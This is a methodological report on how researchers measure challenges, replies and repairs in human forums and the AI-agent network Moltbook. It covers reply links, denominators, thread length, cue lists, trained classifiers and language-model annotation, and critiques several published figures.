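A reply link records which message another message answers. Reddit and Moltbook store one whenever somebody replies to a comment. PTT lists comments without reply links, in a flat list, so a researcher who wanted to know who was disputing whom would have to add the links by hand.

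For the chat logs in *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement* (2018), annotators linked each message to the one or more messages it answered, or to itself if it opened a new conversation. Some cases stayed ambiguous, such as a message that could continue the current conversation or belong to a separate exchange between the same two people. The links also depended on how far back the annotators could look. For one large part of the data, they first saw 100 earlier messages. The researchers later added another 900 lines and rechecked every message that had not seemed to be a reply.

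Hua and colleagues compare every reply with the opening post, so they don't need reply links. Zhang and colleagues do need them, because they look for challenges only in nested comments (replies to other comments). Averaged over the five communities on each site, 66.3% of Reddit comments are nested, compared with 6.4% of Moltbook comments. The search therefore skipped about a third of the comments on Reddit and nearly all of those on Moltbook, including 20,489 of the 22,009 in Moltbook's philosophy community. The count excludes any challenge an agent made to the post itself, or to another agent without using the reply function.

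The choice of denominator can reverse the result. According to Zhang and colleagues' published counts, the cue list matched 769 of the 5,666 nested comments (13.6%) in the five Moltbook communities and about 7.6% of nested comments on Reddit. Dividing the same matches by all comments gives 0.8% for Moltbook and 4.9% for Reddit. Agents therefore seem to challenge nearly twice as often as people by the first calculation and a sixth as often by the second. A paper could report either calculation as the challenge rate, but the matches include false ones, so neither ratio reliably estimates how argumentative agents are.

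Shekkizhar and Earle found that 27% of nested comments on Moltbook shared no words with the message they answered, compared with 56% of comments placed directly under a post. A search limited to nested comments therefore covers the exchanges in which agents respond most closely to one another.

### Who has to answer

Researchers can use stricter or looser criteria for counting Ben's challenge to Ana as answered. The rates below, all from Zhang and colleagues, are based on four different criteria.

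| What must follow the challenge | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone replies directly to it (follow-up) | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| The challenged author returns anywhere beneath it | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| The replies form a chain (multi-turn exchange) | 38.5% | 0.09% |
| The author returns, at least two comments follow, and the author makes a substantive repair (closed loop) | 34.4% | 0.40% |

Moving from follow-up to the closed loop shrinks the difference between the sites from 57 percentage points to 34 but raises the ratio from about 33 to 86. Quoting only the ratio for the strictest rule can therefore make the gap look more dramatic. The multi-turn ratio is over 400, but it is based on about two Moltbook episodes in one community.

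The closed-loop row reports GPT-5.4's stricter repair rate, and its Reddit episodes predate the 2018–2021 comments behind the other rows. Subtracting 34.4% from 40.9% therefore does not give the share of challenges in which the author came back without repairing anything.

Zhang and colleagues define follow-up as a direct reply from anyone, but in their results they describe the same figures as replies from challenged authors. The second description can't be right for Reddit, where 58.8% of challenges got a follow-up but authors returned after only 40.9%. Two of the paper's robustness tables list Reddit follow-up as 40.3%, which probably counts only replies from the challenged author.

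The Moltbook figures conflict in the other direction. In the philosophy community, 1.2% of challenges received a direct reply, yet the author returned after 1.6%. An author can't return beneath a challenge that has no replies, so the two rates probably come from different sets of episodes. The paper's community counts add up to 769 Moltbook challenges, while its overall count is 1,006. These inconsistencies make comparisons between the Moltbook rows unreliable, but they are far too small to explain a 57-point gap.

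The paper also defines a multi-turn exchange as one with a depth greater than 2 in one place and at least 2 in another. The meaning of both definitions depends on whether the challenge itself is level 0 or level 1. If one reply were enough, the multi-turn rate would equal the follow-up rate, but it is 20 points lower. In the paper's worked example from Reddit, the comment labelled as the multi-turn continuation is the second one after the challenge. The rule is therefore most likely a reply and then a reply to that reply, and the two definitions may count from different starting levels. The published figures don't rule out a rule that requires a chain of three replies.

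The length of a chain also differs from the number of comments. If Ana and Dee each reply directly to Ben, two comments follow his challenge but the chain is only one reply long. This may explain why Moltbook had four closed loops but only about two multi-turn exchanges, even though the closed loop seems like the stricter test.

### How long to wait for an answer

People don't always answer a challenge directly beneath it. Ana might post her corrected bus time further down the thread or the next morning. Zhang and colleagues therefore recalculated the repair rate with wider windows, still requiring a repair cue from the challenged author.

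| Where the author's repair may appear | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reply to the challenge | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Next 3 comments in the thread | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Next 5 comments | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Next 10 comments | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Within 1 hour | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| Within 6 hours | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| Within 24 hours | 9.4% | 0.5% |

(The paper's main results give slightly lower rates for direct replies, 2.6% and zero.)

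A window of ten comments could last a few minutes in one forum and a day in another, so windows measured in comments and windows measured in hours suit different forums. On the busy subreddit todayilearned, 0.7% of challenges had a repair within the next three comments, and 7.7% had one within 24 hours. Other people had usually posted the next three comments before the challenged author came back. The pattern was reversed in Moltbook's philosophy community, where four challenges had a repair within the next five comments but none had one within six hours.

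Wider windows also produce more false matches. An author who writes "sorry" to someone else that evening can be counted as repairing the original dispute, and this will happen more often on Reddit because its users return to threads more. False matches probably explain some of the rise from 3.3% to 9.4%, so the widening gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The low Moltbook figure is more reliable, because even the 24-hour window found repairs after only about five of 769 challenges.

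The data also have to cover the whole reply window. If Ben objects an hour before a researcher takes the snapshot, Ana's answer the next day will be missing. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026), a study of Moltbook's first week, counted a comment towards the one-hour reply rate only if the data covered the full hour after it or somebody had already replied. By this rule, 9.82% of comments received a direct reply within an hour. The share of all comments that received one at any time was lower, at 9.60%, because it included comments posted just before the data ended, which had little chance of an answer.

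Half the replies in that study arrived within 4.55 seconds and 98% within five minutes, but casual social communities supplied 85% of the comments. In the communities that Eziz classed as philosophical, only 1.8% of comments received a reply, and the slowest tenth of those replies took about 48 minutes or longer. A five-minute window for Moltbook, chosen from the overall figures, would miss many of the replies in the communities where researchers are most likely to look for challenges.

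Missing data can also look like silence. Eziz's archive has no comments for a 41.7-hour period, though it recorded 38,166 new posts in that time. Leaving out comments posted shortly before the gap did not change the results, but the gap would have been a serious problem for a study of challenges from that weekend.

The dates of a snapshot matter for the same reason. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that only 2.69% of the links formed by one agent commenting on another's post ran in both directions. An earlier study by Holtz put the figure at 19.7% for Moltbook's first three and a half days.

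### Challenges per reply and per thread

Hua and colleagues found that 26.2% of replies on PTT were challenges, compared with 10.0% on Moltbook. They also found at least one challenge in 65.1% of PTT threads and 21.3% of Moltbook threads. The Moltbook figure covers 61 threads and leaves out another 24 that had no relevant reply from anyone except the original poster. If those 24 count as free of challenge, the rate falls to 15.3%. PTT's rate stays the same because all 169 of its threads had a relevant reply. The same codes therefore put PTT's rate at 2.6, 3.1 or 4.3 times Moltbook's, depending on the denominator.

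Rates per thread rise with the length of the thread even if nobody becomes more argumentative. Suppose each reply has the same probability, p, of being a challenge, whatever the other replies contain. The probability that one reply is not a challenge is 1 − p, and the probability that none of n replies is a challenge is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Therefore:

share of threads with at least one challenge = 1 − (1 − p)^n

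| Challenge rate per reply | 1 reply | 4 replies | 12 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 46% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 72% |
| 25% | 25% | 68% | 97% |

A forum where 5% of replies are challenges and each thread has 12 replies has a challenge in more of its threads (46%) than a forum with a 10% rate and 4 replies per thread (34%). Using the share of threads with a challenge to measure how readily members object would therefore rank the two forums in the wrong order.

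The lengths in the table are close to those of real threads. Hua and colleagues' Moltbook threads averaged 3.9 relevant replies, excluding threads with none. Their PTT threads averaged 12.5, although coding stopped after the first 15 replies. If 10% of replies in both groups had been challenges, the formula would give at least one challenge in about 34% of Moltbook threads and 72% of PTT threads.

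The formula shows the direction of the bias but is poor for correcting it. With PTT's actual rate of 26.2% and 12 replies, it predicts a challenge in 97% of threads, but the observed figure is 65.1%. Real challenges cluster because one objection leads to another and some topics are more divisive. Roughly 550 PTT challenges fell in 110 threads, an average of five per thread. Moltbook's 24 challenges fell in 13 threads.

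The same arithmetic reconciles seemingly contradictory descriptions of Moltbook. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found that 6.6% of 11.25 million comments were nested, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that 6.5% of comments received a reply. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 85.6% of threads with any comments were flat, meaning that no comment had a reply. But De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that only 13.2% of discussions with 25 or more comments were flat. If each comment has a 6.6% chance of being nested, the formula predicts that 87% of threads with two comments and 18% of threads with 25 will be flat. Most Moltbook threads are flat because they are short, so the overall share of flat threads is a poor guide to the long ones.

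Which rate to report depends on the question. The rate per reply measures how readily participants object. The rate per thread measures how often a claim draws at least one objection, which may matter more to someone who wants errors caught, since a single good objection can be enough. Adjusting for thread length would remove part of what this reader cares about, because a claim that attracts 12 replies has more chances of meeting a critic. Hua and colleagues rely on the rate per thread for a different reason. It was more robust when they adjusted for coding errors.

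### Leaving out off-topic replies

All of Hua and colleagues' rates above exclude replies that the model coded as off-topic (spam, advertisements, deleted comments and anything unrelated to the post). This filter removed 224 of 463 replies on Moltbook (48.4%) and 104 of 2,210 on PTT (4.7%).

| | PTT | Moltbook | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges as a share of relevant replies | 26.2% | 10.0% | 2.6 |
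| Challenges as a share of all coded replies | 25.0% | 5.2% | 4.8 |

The filter nearly halves the gap. It is reasonable for studying how agents respond when they engage with a post, because a cryptocurrency advertisement should not count as a failure to disagree. It is less suitable for describing what a poster on Moltbook receives, which is about one challenge in every 19 replies. Since the filter affects the two forums so unequally, a study should report both filtered and unfiltered results.

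Of the 224 removals on Moltbook, 65 were plain cases, such as empty or deleted comments. The other 159 depended on the model's judgment, and two human annotators thought that some of the removals they checked were relevant. If all 159 belonged in the analysis and none was a challenge, Moltbook's rate would fall from 10.0% to 6.0%. The rate would be higher than 6.0% if any of them were challenges.

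The filter also affects the rates per thread. A thread whose only replies were spam has no relevant replies left, so it joins the 24 threads that drop out or count as unchallenged. Misclassifying one reply can therefore move a whole thread in or out of the denominator.

### Cutting threads to the same length

One way to control for length is to truncate each thread to its first K relevant replies. Among threads with at least one relevant reply, Hua and colleagues calculated the share with at least one challenge for several values of K.

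| Replies kept | PTT | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 26.0% | 6.6% |
| First 2 | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| First 3 | 40.2% | 14.8% |
| First 5 | 49.1% | 19.7% |
| All coded replies | 65.1% | 21.3% |

The paper says that truncation holds depth constant "by construction", but truncation only sets a maximum. Only 27 of the 61 Moltbook threads have a fourth relevant reply, compared with 160 of the 169 PTT threads. When K is 5, most PTT threads get five chances to contain a challenge, which is more than most Moltbook threads get. The first row gives the fairest comparison, because every thread contributes exactly one reply. PTT's rate in that row is about four times Moltbook's, so thread length can't be the whole explanation, although the Moltbook figure represents only four threads.

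Hua and colleagues also compared only threads with at least three relevant replies. A challenge appeared in 65.5% of the 165 such threads on PTT and 27.8% of the 36 on Moltbook. Because this method sets no maximum length, longer threads still had more chances to contain a challenge. Combining the two methods, by taking only the first three replies from each of these threads, would give every thread the same number of chances.

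Even then, the selection could distort the result, because a challenge can make a thread longer. If Ben's objection draws two more people into the discussion, the thread meets the three-reply minimum because he objected, while a thread in which everyone was content with the first reply is left out. Looking only at the first reply avoids this but misses people who need time to disagree.

Thread length also affects how often consensus "locks", which Hua and colleagues define as no challenge following the first reply that agrees with the post. This happened in 83.6% of Moltbook threads with an agreeing reply and 44.7% of those on PTT. But 18 of the 61 Moltbook threads had only one relevant reply, compared with one of the 169 on PTT. If that reply agreed, the thread counted as locked even though nobody else had said anything relevant. Among threads with at least three relevant replies, the Moltbook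 figure falls to 72.7%, while PTT's hardly changes, at 43.9%.

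## Word lists and trained classifiers

Some researchers find these acts with a cue list. Zhang and colleagues used one to search about 12.7 million Reddit comments, far more than people could read. Others use a classifier, which learns from labelled examples and can take account of context. The two methods gave very different results on Moltbook. The cue list matched 11.2% of the nested comments in the philosophy community, while a classifier found conflict in 0.01% of the pairs of messages it labelled across the site.

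### How a cue search works

The table groups Zhang and colleagues' cues by their apparent purpose. (The challenge list also has versions of three cues without the apostrophe.)

| List | Apparent purpose | Cues |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Asking for grounds | "evidence?", "source?", "prove it", "citation", "why do you think", "how so" |
| Challenge | Asking what something means | "what does that mean", "what do you mean" |
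| Challenge | Rejecting a claim | "wrong", "that's wrong", "that is wrong", "not true", "incorrect", "misleading" |
| Challenge | Disagreeing less directly | "disagree", "no,", "actually", "that doesn't", "i don't think" |
| Challenge | Objecting to conduct | "rule", "stop", "you can't", "not allowed" |
| Repair | Clarifying | "i meant", "what i meant", "to clarify", "let me rephrase" |
| Repair | Admitting an error | "my mistake", "sorry", "apologies", "i was wrong", "i stand corrected", "corrected", "updated" |
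| Repair | Granting a point | "good point", "fair point", "that's fair", "i agree", "i see your point", "you are right", "you're right" |
| Repair | Thanking | "thanks for" |

The software checks whether any challenge cue occurs as a string of characters anywhere in a nested comment, ignoring capitalization. A single match marks the comment as a challenge. The software then looks for a direct reply from the author of the challenged comment and searches it for repair cues in the same way. It never compares the comment with the message it answers, so "You're right, he was wrong" counts as a challenge.

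Ben's reply to Ana from the start of the report shows how haphazard this can be. He wrote, "Are you sure? The timetable at the stop shows nothing after six." The list has no cue for "are you sure", but the software marks his message as a challenge because it contains the word "stop". It would have missed the challenge if he had written "in the shelter" instead of "at the stop", and it would also mark "See you at the stop" as a challenge.

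Matching strings of characters also produces hits inside unrelated words. "No," occurs at the end of "piano," and "casino,", "rule" is in "ruler", and "citation" is in "solicitation". "How so" occurs in "show some" and in "how society", which is probably a common phrase in a philosophy forum. Researchers can prevent these errors by requiring each cue to match whole words, but that would not help with "at the stop", "as a rule" or "I don't disagree", where the cue is a whole word with a different meaning.

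The broadest cues largely determine which comments the list catches. If the list includes "wrong", adding the longer and more reliable phrase "that's wrong" catches no additional comments, because any comment that contains the phrase also contains the word.

### Two published examples

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with one exchange from each site's philosophy community. In the Moltbook exchange, an agent praises "a profound insight" and singles out the other agent's claim that values cannot be reduced to anything simpler. The reply lists implications for ethical AI development, beginning with "Stop trying to compress values into clean rules". It adds that two current methods of training language models are useful but lose information. Nobody answers, and Zhang and colleagues present the exchange as a typical challenge that met with silence.

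The only cues that match in the published lines are "stop" and "rule", which matches inside "rules". Zhang and colleagues dropped both when they tested a shorter list. The agent seems to be telling AI developers in general to stop, not the agent it is answering. Zhang and colleagues define a challenge as a reply that contests the earlier message, and nothing in these lines does so. They call the reply "substantive pushback", but it pushes back against the training methods, and the two agents appear to agree with each other.

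The published comments are cut short, so an objection could come later in the reply. If it doesn't, the lack of an answer is unsurprising, because someone who praised a view and then heard it elaborated has nothing to repair. False matches like this one inflate the number of challenges and lower the share that receive an answer.

The Reddit exchange has the opposite problem. One user asks why people have a drive to find meaning, and another replies that this is like asking why we need to breathe. The reply is a fair example of a challenge, but the published part of it contains none of the cues. The same user's next comment does contain one, "what does that mean?", but Zhang and colleagues label that comment as a continuation of the exchange. The repair search works as intended here, matching the first user's reply, "Yeah I guess you're right", which is a concession.

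### Longer comments collect more false matches

A long comment gives a cue more chances to appear by accident. Suppose accidental matches occur at random, on average once every 500 words. The formula for thread length then applies again, with n now the number of words:

share of comments with a false match = 1 − (1 − 1/500)^n

| Length of comment | Share with a false match |
|---|---|
| 40 words | 8% |
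| 100 words | 18% |
| 200 words | 33% |
| 400 words | 55% |

This could create a difference between agents and people who challenge equally often. Suppose 5% of the comments in both groups are challenges and the list catches all of them. If people write 40 words per comment and agents write 200, the list will mark about 12% of the people's comments and 36% of the agents'. The agents will appear to challenge about three times as often because their comments are longer.

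Comparing comments of similar length handles this better than dividing the matches by the number of words, because one objection in a 200-word comment is as much a challenge as one in a 40-word comment but would give a fifth of the rate. Researchers can also estimate the rate of accidental matches by running the challenge list on opening posts. These do not answer an earlier comment, so nearly every match in them is false. If the list matches agents' opening posts more often per word than people's, its matches in agents' comments are suspect too.

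Length affects the repair search in the same way. When an author returns, a longer reply is more likely to contain "thanks for" or "updated", whether or not it resolves anything.

### What the repair list misses

In Zhang and colleagues' hand-coded sample of 265 items, annotators agreed with 91% of the repairs the repair list marked (precision), but the list found only 48% of the repairs the annotators identified (recall).

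The repairs the list missed were mostly implicit. Some people clarified what they had said without saying so, some added evidence instead of conceding, and some agreed only partly or tentatively. If Ana had answered Ben with a photograph of a newer timetable, or had just written "17:50, then", the list would have missed either reply.

The same thing happened on Moltbook, where the shorter repair list found no direct repairs. Among 100 challenges selected with the shorter cue list, nine had at least one later comment beneath them, and GPT-5.4 judged that five of those nine contained a substantive repair. In one, the challenged agent supplied evidence and clarified its claim.

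The recall of 0.48 describes the sample and probably overstates recall on Reddit as a whole. To estimate recall for the whole site, a researcher has to give matched and unmatched replies their natural proportions, and unmatched replies are far more common. Zhang and colleagues' overall Reddit figures suggest that only about 9% of challenged authors' direct replies contain a repair cue. In the sample, GPT-5.4 judged 45% of the unmatched Reddit replies to be repairs. If that held for all unmatched replies, then of every 100 replies:

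- 9 would match, and about 8 of those would be repairs.
- 91 would not match, and about 41 of those would be repairs.

The list would then find about 8 of 49 repairs, or one in six. This estimate is probably too low, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately filled the sample with likely repairs, so 45% is higher than the repair rate among unmatched replies in general. But it shows how much recall can depend on how the sample was chosen.

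The published description of the sample also has an error. Its four groups of 100, 80, 60 and 50 items add up to 290, not 265. Having 35 matched repairs instead of 60 would correct the total, and it would also give both rates if 32 of the 35 were correct and the 50 unmatched replies contained another 35 repairs. This is only a guess, but the groups as listed cannot by themselves produce a recall as low as 0.48.

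To correct for missed repairs, Zhang and colleagues divide the observed rate by recall. With a recall of 0.48, Reddit's average rate of direct repair rises from 2.6% to 5.4%. If the list finds only one repair in six, the rate rises to about 16%. This method can't correct an observed rate of zero. If a researcher finds no repairs in 1,000 challenges, the highest rate reasonably compatible with that result is about 0.3%, and dividing it by 0.48 gives an upper limit of about 0.6%.

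The precision of 0.91 may not hold for agents either. Most of the matched repairs in the sample came from Reddit because Moltbook had so few. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues had language models respond in threads where somebody had challenged them, and sometimes hid the text of the challenge. When the text was hidden, GPT-5.4 still used a listed repair phrase in about 8% of its responses, and the smaller model gpt-oss-20B did so in 37% to 48%. A model can't repair a problem it hasn't been shown, so these matches are polite wording wrongly counted as repair.

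### How a trained classifier learns

A cue list gives every cue the same weight, whereas a trained classifier learns the weights from examples that people have labelled. Suppose people label a few hundred replies and find that 17 of the 20 containing "disagree" are challenges, but only 3 of the 20 containing "stop" are. The classifier would learn to treat "disagree" as strong evidence of a challenge and "stop" as weak evidence. It then adds up the evidence in each new reply and codes the reply as a challenge if the total is high enough.

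Much of this work belongs to argument mining, the automatic extraction of claims and the relations between them. *Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) reviews 164 studies and describes three approaches. In the oldest, researchers choose the features themselves, such as particular words or grammatical patterns. These systems are easy to interpret but don't generalize well. In the second, which now dominates the labelling of relations between claims, researchers take a neural network already trained on large amounts of ordinary text and train it further on labelled examples. The newest is to prompt a large language model.

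A neural classifier that reads each word in context can learn that "stop" means different things in "the bus stop" and "stop making things up". It can also take two messages together as input and classify how one relates to the other, which a word list can't do.

A trained classifier learns whatever distinguishes the labels in its training data, which may not be the act itself. If most of the disagreements in the data come from heated political debates, the classifier may rely on blunt wording or political topics. It could then score well on similar debates and still miss an agent that calls a post fascinating before explaining why it is mistaken. Bhargava and colleagues note that each domain's conventions and assumed knowledge shape how people express arguments, and that labelling schemes differ between domains. A classifier can therefore perform poorly on text from a new domain, even in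 the same language.

How much a classifier's errors matter depends on what the researcher compares. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, analysed chats in which 277 people asked a language model to explain a board game, black holes or sleep. They used an existing classifier to label the acts in both sides' turns. They mainly compared two sets of instructions for the same model, and found that the model asked more questions to check the person's understanding when the instructions were more detailed. If the classifier misreads the model's style, it probably does so under both sets of instructions, so much of the error cancels out. When researchers compare agents with people, the classifier may misread only one side.

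### A debate classifier on Moltbook

*Form Without Function* used a classifier to test whether agents on Moltbook argue with each other. Ruiz-Dolz, Alemany and colleagues published the classifier in 2021. They took RoBERTa, a neural network trained to predict hidden words in English text, and trained it further on human arguments. The classifier labels a pair of texts as inference (one supports the other), conflict, rephrase or no relation.

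The researchers applied it to 319,092 pairs of a post and its first comment, and to 320,074 pairs of the first and second comments in a chain.

| Label | Share on Moltbook |
|---|---|
| No relation | 64.55% |
| Inference | 34.18% |
| Rephrase | 1.26% |
| Conflict | 0.01% |

If the shares cover all of these pairs, the classifier found only about 64 conflicts in more than 639,000 pairs. *Form Without Function* concludes that agents hardly ever argue.

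The researchers don't appear to have checked the classifier on Moltbook text. They acknowledge as a limitation that they don't know how well a model trained on human debates captures the way agents write. To measure toxic content in another part of the study, they started from 44,376 Moltbook posts that two experts had labelled, but the argument analysis has no equivalent set.

Two versions of the classifier are public, and the study does not specify which one it used. Hugging Face's *Argument Relation Mining*, a page on a site where researchers share models, describes the original version. Its training data was US2016, a collection of American presidential debates and Reddit discussions about them. A later version adds QT30, a collection of episodes of the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. Hugging Face also publishes the later version's results on 4,863 human test pairs. The page doesn't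 state whether the rows or the columns of its results are the true labels. If they are the rows, the classifier marked these pairs as conflicts:

| True label | Test pairs | Marked as conflict | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 211 | 98 | 46% |
| Inference | 840 | 51 | 6.1% |
| Rephrase | 651 | 25 | 3.8% |
| No relation | 3,161 | 13 | 0.4% |

Its recall for conflict was therefore 46%. If the columns are the true labels, it found 98 of 187 conflicts, or 52%. Either way, it missed about half the conflicts in the kind of text it was trained on.

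Missing half the conflicts would not explain a figure as low as 0.01%, since doubling it gives only 0.02%. In the table, the classifier also wrongly marked 0.4% of the unrelated pairs and 6.1% of the inference pairs as conflicts. With these error rates and Moltbook's mix of labels, it should have marked about 2.4% of the Moltbook pairs as conflicts even if no agents disagreed, which is about 240 times the 0.01% it did mark. The discrepancy is even larger if the columns are taken as the true labels.

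The classifier evidently behaved very differently on Moltbook than in its tests, so its test recall can't be used to correct the Moltbook figure. Text length is one likely reason. The training pairs were mostly single claims, whereas the Moltbook pairs were whole posts and comments, and posts that received any response averaged 147 words. A comment may praise most of a post and dispute one sentence of it, but the classifier can give the pair only one label. The classifier also learned from televised debates, so it could miss disagreement expressed in the agents' polite style.

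Another result from the same study suggests that 0.01% is too low an estimate of disagreement. A separate classifier labelled 3.1% of posts and comments as harassment, insults, hate speech or similar abuse. Together, the two figures would mean that the site has hundreds of times more abuse than disagreement, which seems unlikely even though not all abuse is aimed at the message it answers and the abuse classifier makes errors too.

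The 64.55% for "no relation" is also hard to interpret, because researchers have to choose which unrelated pairs to include in the training data. Ruiz-Dolz, Gemechu and colleagues point out in *Looking at the Unseen* that nobody had previously explored how to choose them well. If the unrelated pairs come from different topics, a network can learn to recognise them by their lack of shared words. It might then label "Source?" as unrelated to the claim it challenges. In the human test data, 65% of the pairs were also unrelated. That share reflects how the researchers assembled the data rather than how people argue, but it means that a similar share for agents is not by itself evidence that they are unusually incoherent.

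*Form Without Function* contrasts Moltbook's 0.01% with frequent conflict on human social networks. For the human side, it cites a 2018 publication by Musi rather than running the classifier on a human forum, so there is no human figure from the same method. The classifier might have found very few conflicts between whole posts and comments on Reddit, too.

### How one platform produces 11.2% and 0.01%

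Zhang and colleagues' 11.2% comes from 171 matches among 1,520 nested comments in the philosophy community. Much of the gap between this figure and 0.01% comes from which comments each study examined. A philosophy community should have more debate than the site as a whole, and its agents answer one another in nested comments. Dividing the 171 matches by all 22,009 comments in the community lowers the rate to 0.8%. *Form Without Function* covers posts from across the site and the first one or two comments after each. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, which the researchers attribute to automated commenting.

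The definitions also differ. Zhang and colleagues count a request for evidence as a challenge, but such a request contains no claim that could conflict with the original one. Of the classifier's labels, perhaps only "no relation" would fit it.

The remaining difference arises because the cue list marks far too many comments as challenges and the classifier marks too few. GPT-5.4 confirmed only 22% of a sample of the list's Moltbook matches as challenges. If the same share holds in the philosophy community, about 38 of its 171 matches are real, which is 2.5% of nested comments and 0.17% of all comments. The 0.17% figure is still 17 times the classifier's, and it excludes challenges that the cues missed or that agents addressed directly to a post. For comparison, Hua and colleagues' language model found challenges in 5.2% of all coded replies to gossip posts.

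Hand-coding a small sample would show whether the classifier's figure is roughly right. Two people reading 500 of its Moltbook pairs, chosen at random, would almost certainly find no conflicts if the true rate is 0.01%, but should find about ten if it is 2%. Hand-coding 500 Reddit pairs and running the classifier on them would provide the human baseline that the study lacks.

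## Language models as annotators

A large language model can label discourse acts without a cue list or labelled training examples. The researcher prompts it with the codebook, a message and some of the surrounding conversation, and asks for a label. Because the prompt includes earlier messages, the model can in principle recognise that "See you at the stop" does not dispute anything and that "17:50, then" accepts a correction. But its accuracy varies widely between acts, and small changes to the procedure can alter its labels.

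### Writing the prompt

Hua and colleagues used a typical prompt to label replies on Moltbook and PTT. The model must first state the opening post's judgment in one sentence, and skip the thread if the post doesn't judge an absent person. The prompt then defines the five labels and gives rules for irony and jokes. For each reply, the model must give a label and a reason of at most ten words. If it can't tell how a joke or ironic reply is meant, it must choose the best reading and add "(hard)" to its reason. Researchers can then find these doubtful cases and recalculate the challenge rate without them.

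*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) used logs of almost 18,000 sessions to study how often programmers push back against AI coding agents. Its labels are correction, rejection, failure report and no pushback. The prompt gives examples of each and distinguishes similar labels. For instance, a correction supplies a fix or a new direction, while a rejection only refuses. If the model is uncertain, it should lean towards pushback when the message contains words such as "undo", "wrong" or "never mind". This rule reintroduces a small cue list, so a programmer who asks the agent to undo the programmer's own mistake could be counted as objecting. Corrections also include changes of plan, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". The study found pushback in about 46% of turns, but this is not the agents' error rate.

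Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, asked their models to judge one code at a time as "present", "absent" or "undecidable". This suits separate yes-no decisions on challenge, concession and correction, though the model then has to read every message three times. They also found that models were more accurate with shorter codebooks. The result held after they adjusted for the complexity of the codes, which could have explained part of it because simple codes need less explanation. It therefore makes sense to start with brief definitions and add rules only for errors that occur.

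Most prompts include an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured format that software can read. If the model's output is malformed, the researcher loses the label. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports that both runs of one DeepSeek model failed completely at its highest temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Such failures could distort a comparison between groups if they happen more often with one group's text, for example because agents write longer comments or include code. Researchers should report the number of failures for each group.

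### How much of the conversation to show

A coder cannot classify "Are you sure?" without seeing the message it answers. It is less clear how much more context a model needs, and studies differ widely. Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Annotation Orchestration*, had models label tutors' messages in online maths lessons, showing them only the student's preceding message and the tutor's previous one alongside each message. McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2026), in *The StudyChat Dataset*, gave the model the whole conversation up to the message being labelled. Baumann and colleagues did the same, which made labelling so expensive that they used a cheaper, less accurate model for the full run.

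More text can also make the labels worse. Kim and Mitchell's models were less accurate on longer excerpts, perhaps because these contained more irrelevant details. A researcher can check whether longer context hurts accuracy by coding the pilot sample with both a short and a long context, then seeing which set of labels is closer to the human ones.

Hua and colleagues gave the model up to 15 replies from a thread at once, so later replies could affect how it coded earlier ones, especially in PTT's longer threads. Under the rule for jokes, the model also had to consider the tenor of the thread, so it could have coded a lone ironic objection in an approving thread as agreement. Coding a thread's replies together also tends to produce clustered errors. One human annotator rejected nine of the model's challenge labels on PTT, and all nine came from four threads.

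Length limits can also affect the two groups differently. In the step that identified gossip, the model saw up to 4,000 characters of each PTT post but only 1,200 of each Moltbook post. Chinese characters also carry more meaning than English letters, so the real difference was larger. The model could have missed an agent's criticism of someone at the end of a long post. Most Moltbook posts are short, so this probably didn't affect the results much, but with the same limit, a study of long comments could miss many challenges.

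### Pilot, held-out sample and full run

Researchers usually try the codebook on a small pilot sample, revise it, and then test it on messages they didn't use for the revisions. McNichols and colleagues' study shows why the second sample matters. They wanted to sort 16,851 messages that students sent to a chatbot into 8 broad categories, such as conceptual questions and requests to check work, and 31 specific ones. Two people coded 150 messages, compared their labels and revised the instructions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

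| Coders and sample | Broad labels | Specific labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, pilot messages, after revisions | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Four people, same messages | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Four people, 154 new messages | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 with the four people, new messages | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The two people who had revised the instructions agreed with each other much more than members of the larger group did. For the broad labels, agreement fell again on new messages. The model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, which is only a moderately good result because the people often disagreed.

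Revising a prompt to fix its errors can also make it look better than it is. *From Tool to Teammate* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by having AI coding agents revise the prompts. The task was to label chatbot sessions from a university maths course, for instance by whether the student wanted to understand something or just wanted the answer. Each agent ran its prompt on 80 sessions that people had labelled, analysed the disagreements and rewrote the instructions, repeating this about ten times. Agreement with the human labels (kappa) rose from about 0.70 to between 0.91 and 0.93. In a second test, the agents revised their prompts on 60 sessions and the researchers scored those prompts on the other 20, rotating the groups. Average kappa was 0.72 to 0.78, so most of the apparent improvement did not carry over to new sessions.

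The best of these averages, 0.78, covers all the labels, on which the human coders' agreement was 0.89. Chen and colleagues describe the model's score as matching human reliability, but 0.78 was the human coders' agreement on the students' intent alone.

The agents also made some prompts worse. One added a rule that requests containing "prove" showed a wish to understand, and the model then applied it to "prove 2+2=4 for me". Another shortened the prompt to save money, after which only 7 of the 80 sessions produced readable output. However, the error analysis uncovered a rule missing from the codebook. The human coders had consistently treated "I don't know" as a sign that a student was still engaged, while under the prompt it counted as possible frustration. Adding the coders' rule raised kappa for that set of labels from 0.64 to 0.73. Coders of challenges may follow similar unwritten rules,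 such as ignoring a "no" that only expresses surprise.

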